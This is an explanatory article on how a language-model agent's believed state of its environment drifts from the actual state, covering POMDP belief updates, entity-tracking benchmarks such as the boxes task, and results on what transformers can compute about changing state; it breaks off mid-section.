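# When a language-model agent's picture of its environment no longer matches the environment

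## What an agent believes about its environment, and how that belief goes wrong

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model receives a task and some text about the situation, then writes a command, such as one to copy a file. The software runs the command and adds any printed output to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Coding assistants work this way, as do experimental agents that edit databases or move through simulated rooms. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, the main output of such a program is often the files it changes on the user's machine rather than a message.

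An agent bases every command on some picture of the files, records or rooms at that moment. The actual state of the environment is the facts at that moment, and the believed state is what the agent's answers, internal activations or actions imply it takes those facts to be. The two can differ with no visible sign, and an ordinary command can then destroy data, as when a user lost files through Google's Gemini CLI in 2025. Belief drift is a mismatch between the two states that persists or grows over a run of actions. "Belief" here is a name for measured behaviour and internal representations, with no claim about an inner life. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, and other researchers in the field can be read the same way.

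An agent's picture of its environment can be wrong because a command's output shows only a small part of the environment's state. In a Unix shell, `ls` prints the names of files but not their contents, and `cp`, the copy command, prints nothing when it succeeds. Other people and programs may also change the environment between commands.

### States, observations and beliefs

Operations research and robotics had a formal account of this situation long before language models. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for a robot in an office building whose movements and sensors are both unreliable. Their model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), has these parts:

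- a set of states, where a state *s* describes everything about the environment that bears on what happens next;
- a set of actions, and a transition function *T(s, a, s′)*, the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a set of observations, and an observation function *O(s′, a, o)*, the probability of receiving observation *o* when action *a* has led to *s′*;
- a reward function, which scores each action in each state.

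The agent never observes the state directly, so it keeps a belief state *b*, which assigns a probability *b(s)* to every possible state *s*. It needs these probabilities rather than a single best guess because the right action often depends on how uncertain it is. For example, a lost robot may do better to look for a landmark than to keep moving.

After each action the belief changes in two steps. The agent first predicts what the action did:

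$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

Then it corrects the prediction by what it observed:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\;\bar b(s')}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The prediction computes where the action would have led from each state the environment might have been in. The correction multiplies each state's predicted probability by the probability that the state would have produced the observation. The denominator only makes the results add up to 1.

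Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that tries to move past the end of the row stays put. The robot starts with a belief of one third on each ordinary square and moves east. The prediction step gives 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four squares. The robot does not observe the goal, so the third number drops to zero and the rest scale up to 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. A second move east, again without observing the goal, gives 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot is never told that a particular move failed, but its belief still reflects its uncertainty about where it is, because the transition function gives every move a 0.1 probability of failure.

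### An agent with only its text history

A correctly computed belief state contains all the information from the past that helps to estimate the present. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) states that an agent with such a belief state does not need to keep an explicit record of its actions and observations.

The typical language-model agent keeps a record of its actions and observations but has no belief state. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, ReAct, in which the program appends every action and observation to one growing text and the model must infer the current state from that text each time it chooses an action. OpenAI likewise describes an agent that sends earlier messages and tool calls back to the model with each new turn. No component performs the prediction and correction steps that would update a belief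 state. If the model does something equivalent, it does so within the computation that produces its next words, and it may do so differently from one step to the next.

Some designs add a separate store for the agent's beliefs. *EvoBelief* (2026) keeps one record of what currently holds, which resets at the end of each episode, and a lasting record of how the environment responds to actions. The first corresponds loosely to the belief state and the second to the transition function. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), a claim enters the agent's state only after ordinary program code has confirmed that the environment's response matches a prediction logged before the action. Neither design attempts the full calculation over all possible states, which would be infeasible for a real file system. Just three files that can each be missing or hold one of three versions have 64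 joint states.

### Four ways to read a belief

The believed state has no fixed location in such an agent, so researchers have to infer it, which they can do in four ways.

The simplest way to find out what an agent believes about its environment is to ask it. The experimenter stops the run, appends a question such as "is any door open?" and records the answer. Okcu and colleagues wrote 38 such questions for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that had to fetch a key and pass through a locked door in a small grid drawn in text.

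A bare answer hides how close the call was, and the log-odds of the answer recover it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, study an agent that moves files, some of them locked. They append a question about a file *f* and compute

$$s_f = \log p(\text{locked}) - \log p(\text{unlocked})$$

for the next word. Zero means that the model finds the two words equally likely, and a value of 2 means that it gives "locked" about 7.4 times the probability of "unlocked". Wang and colleagues make the same calculation with "yes" and "no", and then subtract the value that the question receives with no history in front of it, because a model may lean towards "yes" whatever has happened.

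Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from the model's internal activations rather than from its words. Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

An agent's actions are also evidence of what it believes. If an agent follows the rule against moving locked files and moves a file, it presumably believes the file is unlocked. But an agent that moves a locked file may wrongly believe it is unlocked, or may correctly believe it is locked without that belief affecting its choice. Okcu and colleagues try to separate these two cases. They estimate from the agent's choices how much it values each state, then measure how far an action falls short of the best one under the probed belief.

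These readings can disagree about the same decision. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model chose to walk into a wall but, when asked, correctly reported that the way was blocked. On 15 matched states, its answers about blocked neighbouring cells were always right, while probes on the activations from the original decision were right in 73% to 100% of cases, depending on the direction. This doesn't establish that asking is the better method, because the model is run again to answer the question, and the question may prompt it to work out something that played no part in its decision.

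Mouseli and Moayedi found a similar split in two Qwen models. When they placed an accurate table of every file's lock status directly before the command, the log-odds separated locked from unlocked files almost perfectly. But when acting without written reasoning, one model still aimed 32 of its 101 attempted moves or deletions at locked files, and the other aimed 20 of 128. The researchers also swapped activations between two versions of a history and found that the answer to the question depended mostly on the words of the question, while the action depended more on the rest of the history. A good readout is therefore weak evidence about what the agent will do, at least when it acts without reasoning first.

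### Where a mismatch begins

A mismatch can start when the model wrongly predicts an action's effect. The command works as its manual describes, but the model expected something else, for example that `cp` would refuse to overwrite an existing file. Wang and colleagues found this in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. They took 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed, and measured the log-odds of its belief at successive moments. The log-odds were near zero before the action. After the action, but before the agent received an observation, the belief was already strongly wrong. The observation mostly failed to correct it, which they call belief inertia. Because they selected cases that had gone wrong, the experiment shows when the error arose but not how common it is.

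In a silent failure, an action misses its intended effect but returns no error. The agent's prediction would have been right had the action worked. The correction step cannot help if success and failure produce the same text, because *O(s′, a, o)* is then the same for both and the predicted probabilities don't change. The agent's belief then allows for failure only if its prediction did, as the robot's did. An agent that assumes every command without an error succeeded gives failure no probability.

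An outside change is a change to the environment that the agent did not cause, such as a colleague editing a file or a scheduled job deleting one. If the agent is not notified of the change, it can find out only by checking the environment again, not by reasoning over its text history.

The remaining source of false beliefs is evidence that the agent has in its context but combines incorrectly. Mouseli and Moayedi built their task around this error. A background job occasionally flips the lock on a random file and reports which file it flipped, but not whether the file is now locked. The history always contains enough information to work this out. For example, a file that began locked and has flipped three times is unlocked.

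All of these differ from losing a fact from the context. The prompt grows with the conversation, and every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. When an early observation no longer fits and the program cuts it or summarises it away, a longer window or a search through stored notes could bring it back. Neither would help when the model wrongly combines facts that are all still present, or when an action fails silently and its result never appears in the text.

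In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify the distinction. They used a version of LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, in which the prompt contains every relevant fact by design. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions, and AI judges from two model families agreed that in 16 of the 36 it had answered from a stale or incomplete version of facts in the prompt. Human annotators assigned fewer failures to that category, so 16 is best treated as an upper bound. The test also covers conversations rather than environments in which an agent acts. Still, some failures of this type evidently occur even when the prompt contains all the relevant facts.

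### What authors mean by "drift"

Fan and colleagues call the failure they counted "state drift" and use the term only when the relevant fact is in the context. *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses the term for any persistent divergence between the agent's textual state and the true one, including divergence caused by changes the agent never observed. Its simple and useful measure takes the proportion of facts about the environment that are missing or wrong in the agent's text at each step, and adds these proportions up across steps. Its experiments cover only one small model (gemma-2b-it) on two toy tasks, so they can show that such drift occurs but provide little evidence of how often.

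The term "belief drift" is no more settled. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) uses it for an agent that stays overconfident in a mistaken belief after contradicting observations. That is narrower than any mismatch that persists or grows, whatever its origin. Other papers use "drift" for problems that have little to do with the state of an environment. *BeliefShift* (2026) applies it to a user whose opinion changes under repeated nudging from the model. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* is mainly about agents that lose track of their goal, which can happen even when an agent knows exactly which files exist.

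### Three files and five commands

An invented example shows how one silent failure spreads. An agent knows that a directory holds version 3 of a text in `draft.txt`, version 2 in `report.txt` and version 1 in `backup.txt`. Its task is to publish the draft as the report, back up the result and tidy away the draft. It does not know that `report.txt` is write-protected, which plain `ls` does not show. The agent ends its first copy command with `2>/dev/null`, a common way to discard error messages, and the software returns only printed text to the agent.

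Each cell of the table gives the contents of draft, report and backup, in that order.

| Command | Text returned | Believed state | Actual state | Mismatched entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | v3, v2, v1 | v3, v2, v1 | 0 |
| `ls` | the three file names | v3, v2, v1 | v3, v2, v1 | 0 |
| `cp draft.txt report.txt 2>/dev/null` | nothing | v3, **v3**, v1 | v3, **v2**, v1 | 1 |
| `cp report.txt backup.txt` | nothing | v3, **v3**, **v3** | v3, **v2**, **v2** | 2 |
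| `rm draft.txt` | nothing | gone, **v3**, **v3** | gone, **v2**, **v2** | 2 |
| `cat report.txt` | v2 | gone, v2, **v3** | gone, v2, **v2** | 1 |

Only the first copy failed. The second worked, but it spread the error to another file because the agent reasoned correctly from a false belief. After `rm` deletes the draft, no copy of version 3 exists, but the agent believes there are two. By the preprint's measure, the drift at the five steps is 0, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, for a total of 2.

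The last row assumes an agent that accepts what `cat` prints and corrects only its entry for the report. The entry for the backup stays wrong, although the context now contains the evidence to correct it. The backup is a copy of the report, and the report hasn't changed since the copy was made, so the backup should match what `cat` printed. The mismatch began with a silent failure, but it continues because the agent combines the evidence wrongly.

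A POMDP agent would do better. Suppose it gives the first copy a 5% chance of failing silently and trusts the other commands. The copy prints nothing whether it succeeds or fails, so the agent remains 95% confident that the report holds version 3. After the second copy, it assigns 95% to "both files hold version 3" and 5% to "both hold version 2". When `cat` prints version 2, the agent rules out the first possibility and corrects its belief about both files at once. The 5% would also have mattered earlier, when the agent was about to delete `draft.txt`, because it was the chance that this file held the only copy of version 3, and running `cat` before the deletion would have saved the text.

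## Written tests that move objects between boxes

Researchers can isolate errors like the uncorrected backup entry in the three-file example by giving a model a complete and accurate written account of what changed and asking for the result. This tests entity tracking, which is working out where named objects are, or what properties they have, from a starting state and a sequence of changes. Much of the evidence comes from the boxes task, which Kim and Schuster introduced in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023).

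### Seven boxes and twelve operations

Each scenario opens with a sentence that lists the contents of seven boxes. A box holds at most three objects, drawn from a list of 100 ordinary nouns. Twelve operations follow, each of which puts objects into a box, removes them or moves them to another box. A program picks each operation at random from those possible at that point. The model then has to complete a phrase such as "Box 6 contains". The question can be about any of the seven boxes and can come after zero to twelve operations, so each scenario yields 7 × 13 = 91 questions. There are 2,200 scenarios. An answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and no others, in any order.

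One of Kim and Schuster's examples has five operations. Box 0 holds a painting and Box 1 holds a bell throughout. The other boxes change as follows, with each change in bold.

| Operation | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 | Box 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | guitar | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical | disk, wire | glass, knife |
| Move the glass from Box 6 to Box 4 | guitar | egg, mirror, sheet | **chemical, glass** | disk, wire | **knife** |
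| Put the gift into Box 5 | guitar | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical, glass | **disk, wire, gift** | knife |
| Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6 | **empty** | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical, glass | disk, wire, gift | **knife, guitar** |
| Put the milk into Box 4 | empty | egg, mirror, sheet | **chemical, glass, milk** | disk, wire, gift | knife, guitar |
| Remove the mirror and the sheet from Box 3 | empty | **egg** | chemical, glass, milk | disk, wire, gift | knife, guitar |
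| Operations that touched the box | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The text contains five operations, but the question about Box 6 depends on only two. The question about Box 0 depends on none, and a model can answer it by copying "the painting" from the opening sentence. Each operation touches at most two boxes, so a model can answer a large share of the questions by copying, and a single average would give it credit for that. Kim and Schuster therefore report accuracy separately for each number of operations that touched the queried box. An object can go into a box and come out again, so they also distinguish boxes that ended with different contents from boxes that ended as they began.

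Kim and Schuster reanalysed a 2021 experiment by other researchers, in which probes recovered the contents of about 75% of the beakers in a set of stories about coloured liquids. They found that 87.6% of the cases were trivial because the beaker either had not changed or had ended up empty, which a single word such as "drain" could reveal. On the remaining 12.4%, the probes were right 3.1% of the time.

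Their random baseline is deliberately strong. It guesses between zero and three objects, drawn only from those in the same clause as the queried box. For Box 6 these are the glass, the knife and the guitar. If each size of guess is equally likely, the baseline has one chance in twelve of giving exactly the knife and the guitar. Drawing from all 13 objects in the text would reduce that to one in 312. To beat the baseline, a model has to use the information about which objects went in and which came out, as well as find the objects mentioned alongside a box.

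### Which models passed in 2023

Kim and Schuster gave each model two solved examples and then the test question. Of the four models in their main comparison, only OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from the GPT-3.5 series, consistently beat the baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. After seven operations on the same box, it still listed the contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases. Google's two Flan-T5 models, with 250 million and 3 billion parameters, mostly repeated the opening description. GPT-3 davinci, with 175 billion, did too, though it copied less reliably as the number of operations grew.

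Two variations tested how text-davinci-003 was tracking the boxes' contents. In the first, the solved examples used different objects and phrasing from the test. Accuracy fell only a little, and only beyond two operations, so the model was not simply filling slots in a pattern. The second added an operation that moves "the contents" of one box to another without naming them, so following it requires knowing what was already in the box. Here accuracy fell quickly towards the baseline as the number of operations increased. Shell commands often have this form. For example, `mv drafts/* archive/` moves whatever is in the `drafts` folder without naming the files.

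T5, a small model, could also learn the task. After training on boxes examples, it was almost perfect on new scenarios in the same format. When its training examples had at most two operations, it still answered more than 45% of test examples with more operations correctly. But when the phrasing also differed between training and test, it did no better than the baseline.

All of these models are now several generations old, and their scores matter mainly because they raised the question of why GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-3. The two series had two known differences: GPT-3.5 was trained on computer code and on human feedback. Kim and Schuster compared six models from the two series and found that the three trained on code did better than the three that weren't. One of the successful models had received no training on human feedback, which suggested that the code was responsible. But OpenAI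 had disclosed little else about how the two series differed, so another difference could have explained the result.

### Training on code, mathematics and chat

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with open models whose training is better documented. They compared each model with a version that its developers had trained further on code: Llama 2 with Code Llama, DeepSeek with DeepSeek-Coder, and Gemma with CodeGemma. They kept the task and the two solved examples the same, but forced the answers into the right format because smaller models often left boxes out.

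The code-trained versions of Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters, and of DeepSeek at 7 billion, did consistently better than the base versions when at least one operation had touched the box. The gains were minor for Llama 2 7B and Gemma. Neither version of Llama 2 7B beat the random baseline on any box that an operation had touched, and neither version of Gemma beat it beyond two operations. Kim and colleagues conclude that code brings consistent improvements across model families and sizes, which seems too strong for the small models. They suggest that both model size and the amount of code matter. DeepSeek-Coder was trained on 2 trillion extra tokens (words or pieces of words), and Code Llama on 500 billion.

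Further training on mathematics made little difference. A version of Llama 7B trained on arithmetic shows why the results have to be split:

| Model | All questions | No operation touched the box | At least one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 28.67% | 97.93% | 4.34% |
| Llama 7B with arithmetic training | 27.55% | 89.33% | 5.85% |

The original model had a higher overall average but scored lower on the only questions that require tracking, and neither model beat the baseline on those questions. Among larger models, Code Llama 34B scored 45.46% on boxes affected by at least one operation, and Llemma 34B, which is Code Llama 34B with further mathematics training, scored 47.86%. For Mistral, the version trained on mathematics problems did worse than the original in most cases.

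Chat tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and converse, helped models without extra training on code, especially the smaller ones. It had mixed effects on models with that training, but the study's best result came from a model with both, the instruction-tuned Code Llama 70B. It correctly answered 64.9% of the questions that required tracking, those about boxes that at least one operation had affected.

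Kim and Schuster guess that training on code helps because a program is hard to continue correctly without following its variables. After the lines `x = 3`, `y = x` and `x = 5`, the value of `y` is still 3, and a model can predict the next lines better if it has kept track of this. In ordinary prose, losing track of something seldom affects prediction so directly. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. None of the pairs includes a model trained further on an equal amount of ordinary text, so part of the gain could come from extra training of any kind. The mathematics comparison is weaker still, because one of its datasets was about a hundredth the size of Code Llama's code data.

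### The same question in short stories

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) dispute how much the boxes results show about entity tracking in general. They argue that the numbered boxes make the task resemble running a program, which could itself explain why code helps. They wrote short stories about someone tidying a room, with up to four objects and four places, and asked where one object ended up. They also tested 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer.

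The people averaged 79.3% on a version with two possible continuations, where guessing gives 50%. The Pythia models rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and Drożdż and Heilbron report that they reached the human level at 410 million. Two models of about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were nearly perfect at every level of complexity. Replacing the objects with invented words or abstract nouns like "happiness" changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, so the models weren't relying on where the original objects usually go.

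The finding that small models can do this is convincing, but the structure of the stories makes them easier than the boxes. In the sample stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the last sentence to move an object also names its final place, so a reader can find that sentence and ignore the rest. Working out the contents of a box usually requires combining several sentences that add or remove objects. The human comparison also favors the models, since the people could not take notes. Kim and Schuster report that they had no trouble with the boxes when they could reread the text. The stories also cannot settle the role of code, as Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge, because there is some code in the training data of both Pythia and OLMo 2, the other family they tested at several sizes.

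### Swaps and switches

In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) used even smaller worlds and counted every update, up to ten. In LinearWorld, three people stand in a line and swap positions, and the question is whether one is now to the left or right of another. In HandSwap, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing, and they swap what they hold. Lights has three rooms and five switches, and the question is whether the light in a given room is on.

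Each task has 50 scenarios. The researchers asked the question after every update, and ran each model with and without an instruction to write out its reasoning. The table gives accuracy on HandSwap after selected numbers of swaps, and on Lights after ten presses. The last row shows the accuracy of a program that always answers from the starting state.

| Model | 0 swaps | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Lights, 10 presses |
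|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Mixtral, reasoning | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
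| Llama 3 70B, reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Ignores updates | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

With 50 scenarios, a score near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so only large differences are informative. Every model answered perfectly before the first swap, which shows that it could interpret the question. By the fifth swap, GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Llama 3 8B scored no better than the program that ignores updates. GPT-4o made almost no errors.

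Rezaee and colleagues describe this as a gap between an older generation (GPT-3.5 and Mixtral) and a newer one (GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B). Size also plays a part, since Llama 3 8B belongs to the newer generation but did as badly as the older models. Llama 3 70B needed written reasoning to stay above the baseline on HandSwap. GPT-4o apparently did not, but its answers grew longer with the number of updates whether or not the prompt asked for reasoning (correlations of 0.91 and 0.85). It was probably writing out the steps anyway, in which case its scores are weak evidence of what it can do without them.

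Accuracy also depends on the kind of update. Llama 3 70B without reasoning did much better on Lights than on HandSwap. In the sample Lights prompt, every switch sets a light to on or off regardless of its previous state, so only the last relevant press matters, much as the last sentence does in the tidying stories. The effect of a swap depends on who holds what at that moment, so this shortcut doesn't work in HandSwap. Models also did better in a variant of LinearWorld where people moved by a stated number of units. They added up one person's moves, which works in any order.

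### What a reading test leaves out

Most of the models with published results on these tasks are old. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how models arrive at their answers in the boxes task, and also finds that altered versions of the task expose errors with removed objects. It covers three models from 2023 and 2024, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 70B. There appear to be no published boxes scores for models released in 2026. Given GPT-4o's results on ten swaps, a current model that reasons before answering would probably do well on twelve operations, but nobody seems to have checked, and tests of long running totals require far more steps.

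Newer models would not remove the design's main limit, which is that the model only reads about changes and never acts or receives observations. In POMDP terms, the starting state is known, every transition is certain, and only the prediction step remains. If the three-file example were written as a boxes problem, its first copy command would become a sentence stating that version 3 is now in the report. A perfect solver would answer that the report holds version 3, and the test would mark this correct, although the actual copy had failed.

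## What transformers can compute about a changing state, and what probes find

A model that solves the boxes task has to repeat the prediction step of a belief update many times. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. The text enters as tokens, each with its own list of activations. Within a layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens to each token, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. Each layer processes all the prompt's tokens at the same time. A history of two thousand commands therefore passes through the same number of layers as a history of twenty before the model produces its next token, although it has a hundred times as many changes to follow.

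Theorists have worked out which state-tracking problems a transformer could solve in principle. Other researchers have trained probes and altered activations to find out what real models do.

### Four swaps of five objects

Theoretical work mostly studies a simplified form of state tracking in which objects are only rearranged. Five objects, A to E, occupy positions 1 to 5, and each update swaps two objects.

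| Update | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | B | C | D | E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | **C** | B | **A** | D | E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C | B | **E** | D | **A** |
| Swap positions 2 and 4 | C | **D** | E | **B** | A |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | **D** | **C** | E | B | A |

A permutation is any of the 120 rearrangements of the five objects. The permutation word problem is to find the product of a sequence of permutations, which is the single permutation that has the same effect as the whole sequence. ("Word" is the algebraic term for such a sequence.) Order matters, since swapping positions 3 and 5 before positions 1 and 3 would have given E B A D C after two steps, not C B E D A.

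Ordinary text and code can contain this problem, although it looks artificial. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives three examples: five people trading coins, a line of Python that swaps two entries in a list, and chess moves written as a starting square and a target square. A script that swaps the names of five files has the same structure.

Other kinds of update are easier. Merrill and colleagues describe a world with a single light switch, where all that matters is whether the number of flips is odd or even. The file locks in Mouseli and Moayedi's task work the same way.

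### Why a fixed number of layers runs out

The argument treats a transformer as a circuit, a network of simple gates whose depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve when their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. These circuits may include gates that check whether at least *k* of their inputs are on. Earlier work showed that a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. A larger class, NC¹, allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that any problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as a five-object permutation problem. If one fixed transformer could solve that problem at every length, the two classes would be the same.

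Most computer scientists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and colleagues note that nobody has even proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰. The limit also concerns exact answers for sequences of every length, so it does not rule out a transformer that is always right up to, say, a thousand swaps.

The TC⁰ result also assumes that the number of bits per activation can grow slowly with the length of the text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, instead fixed the number of bits and rounded after every addition, as real hardware does. They proved that such a transformer is weaker still and, once the text is long enough, cannot even tell whether a switch has flipped an odd number of times.

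State-space models such as Mamba, a rival design, keep a running memory by updating a list of numbers at each token. Merrill and colleagues proved that the common versions are nonetheless confined to TC⁰, as transformers are. In their experiments, neither these models nor transformers learned to compose permutations of five objects with a fixed number of layers, but a simple recurrent network learned to do so with one. A single-layer state-space model also succeeded when they made its update rule depend on the token it was processing.

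### Combining changes in pairs

Depth is much less of an obstacle when the model doesn't have to apply the changes one after another. In the example above, the first two swaps together move the contents of position 1 to position 5, position 3 to position 1, and position 5 to position 3. The last two together move the contents of position 1 to position 2, position 2 to position 4, and position 4 to position 1. Combining these two results gives the final arrangement. For example, C starts in position 3, moves to position 1 after the first pair of swaps, and ends in position 2 after the second.

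A network can compute both summaries at the same time, so four swaps need two rounds of combination. Eight swaps need three rounds, and 100 need seven, because seven doublings reach 128. A summary records where the contents of each position will go, not which object is there now, so it can be applied to any starting state.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) describes methods that replace many sequential steps with a few parallel layers, and reports that transformers learn them through ordinary training. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that pairwise combination works in a transformer close to the standard design. Such a transformer can simulate any finite automaton if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. A finite automaton is a machine that has a fixed set of states and changes state with each symbol it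 reads. The same weights work for every input length because the network repeats one block of layers more times for longer inputs.

From this result, Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for sequences of up to 107 symbols in ordinary models, whose depth is fixed. The 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B are enough for about 440,000, so every four extra layers double the length a model can handle. Making the network wider is far less efficient, since the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length.

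These figures come from a proof that suitable weights exist. The proof assumes idealised attention, which attends equally to the best-matching tokens and not at all to the rest. It also assumes that each layer can select part of a token's activations before normalising them. Training might not find such weights, although Merrill and Sabharwal report that the depth their models needed in practice was close to the predicted depth.

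Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, worked out the minimum depth instead. They represent a problem as a graph in which each new state depends on earlier ones. If the longest chain of dependencies has *n* steps, they show that a transformer needs at least

$$L_{\min} = \lceil \log_2(n+1) \rceil$$

attention layers. This assumes that one layer can connect only states that depend on each other directly. In their test, each block of eight numbers pointed to places in the block before it, and the model had to follow the pointers back through as many as 15 links. The formula gives a minimum of four layers. Models with one, two and three layers reached 49.9%, 77.6% and 90.9% accuracy, and the standard design needed four or five layers to reach 100%.

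Fagnou and colleagues then changed the attention operation so that one layer could follow a chain of any length. If a matrix *A* records which tokens attend to which, *A*² records the connections over two links, *A*³ those over three, and so on. Their layer sums all these powers, giving higher powers less weight. The sum has a closed form, so the layer can compute it without repeated passes. One such layer solved the pointer task, so the need for several layers comes from standard attention rather than from the task.

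By their formula, even a chain of twelve box operations needs only four layers. A lack of layers therefore probably doesn't explain an 80-layer model's errors on the boxes task, although the boxes can be in far more states than five objects in a row can.

### Writing the state down

A model can also avoid the depth limit by writing out intermediate states before it answers. For the four swaps, it would write CBADE, CBEDA, CDEBA and DCEBA. To produce each state, it only has to apply one swap to the previous state.

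Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton by writing out its states. In their construction, the model reads *n* symbols and then writes the automaton's state after each of them. It computes each new state from the next symbol and the previous state, which is the token it has just written. It uses attention to find the next symbol, based on how many states it has already written. The whole answer takes *n* + 1 tokens. A much shorter text would not be enough, since they also proved that a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little computational power.

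Merrill and Sabharwal's proof assumes idealised attention, activations whose precision grows slowly with length, and a slightly generalised form of normalisation. The claim that a transformer *cannot* do the same without written steps depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, which is unproved. They also note that their proof covers what a transformer can express and doesn't show that training will teach it to use the steps well.

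Zhiyuan Li, Liu and their co-authors proved a similar result for activations with a fixed number of bits. With *T* written steps, a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit of *T* gates by writing the output of one gate at each step. Within a single pass, only higher layers can use a result computed in a late layer. Once the model writes that result as a token, every layer can use it in the next pass. This also fits an earlier experiment they cite, in which a model that wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning did no better than one that answered at once. However, their theorem allows different weights for each input length, so it doesn't guarantee that one model works for all lengths.

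They also trained small transformers on permutations of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, which is what guessing a number from one to five would give. A model that wrote its steps solved the task well. To test whether the steps helped only by giving the model more examples to learn from, the researchers trained another model to predict the same intermediate results while it read the input, but did not feed those results back to it. This model did not solve the task well.

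An agent's text history does not provide this benefit on its own, because a command such as `cp` describes a change to the files without giving their resulting contents. Unless the model writes out what the files now contain, it has to work out the result of the whole sequence of commands in a single forward pass.

### What small models learn from permutations

A proof that a method is possible does not establish which method a trained model uses. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, with three objects and with five. They trained small models to output the objects' arrangement after each permutation, usually starting from Pythia-160M, a pretrained model with 160 million parameters.

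They considered four methods. The sequential method applies one more permutation in each layer. The parallel method finishes in a fixed number of layers but works only for three objects, where two counts determine the arrangement. The associative method is the pairwise combination described above.

The last method, called parity-associative, starts with parity. Any permutation is a series of swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The model can find the parity of a whole sequence by counting the odd permutations in it, which takes only a few layers. The parity rules out half of the possible arrangements. In the five-object example, four swaps make the result even, which leaves 60 of the 120. The model then uses pairwise combination to decide among the rest.

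To tell the methods apart, Li, Guo and Andreas trained probes for the arrangement and for its parity at each layer. They also used activation patching, which tests whether the model uses the information in a set of activations. They ran the model on a sequence and then on an altered copy in which only the first permutation was different. Next they repeated the altered run, but overwrote the activations of the first *t* tokens at one layer with those from the original run. They measured how far this restored the original answer:

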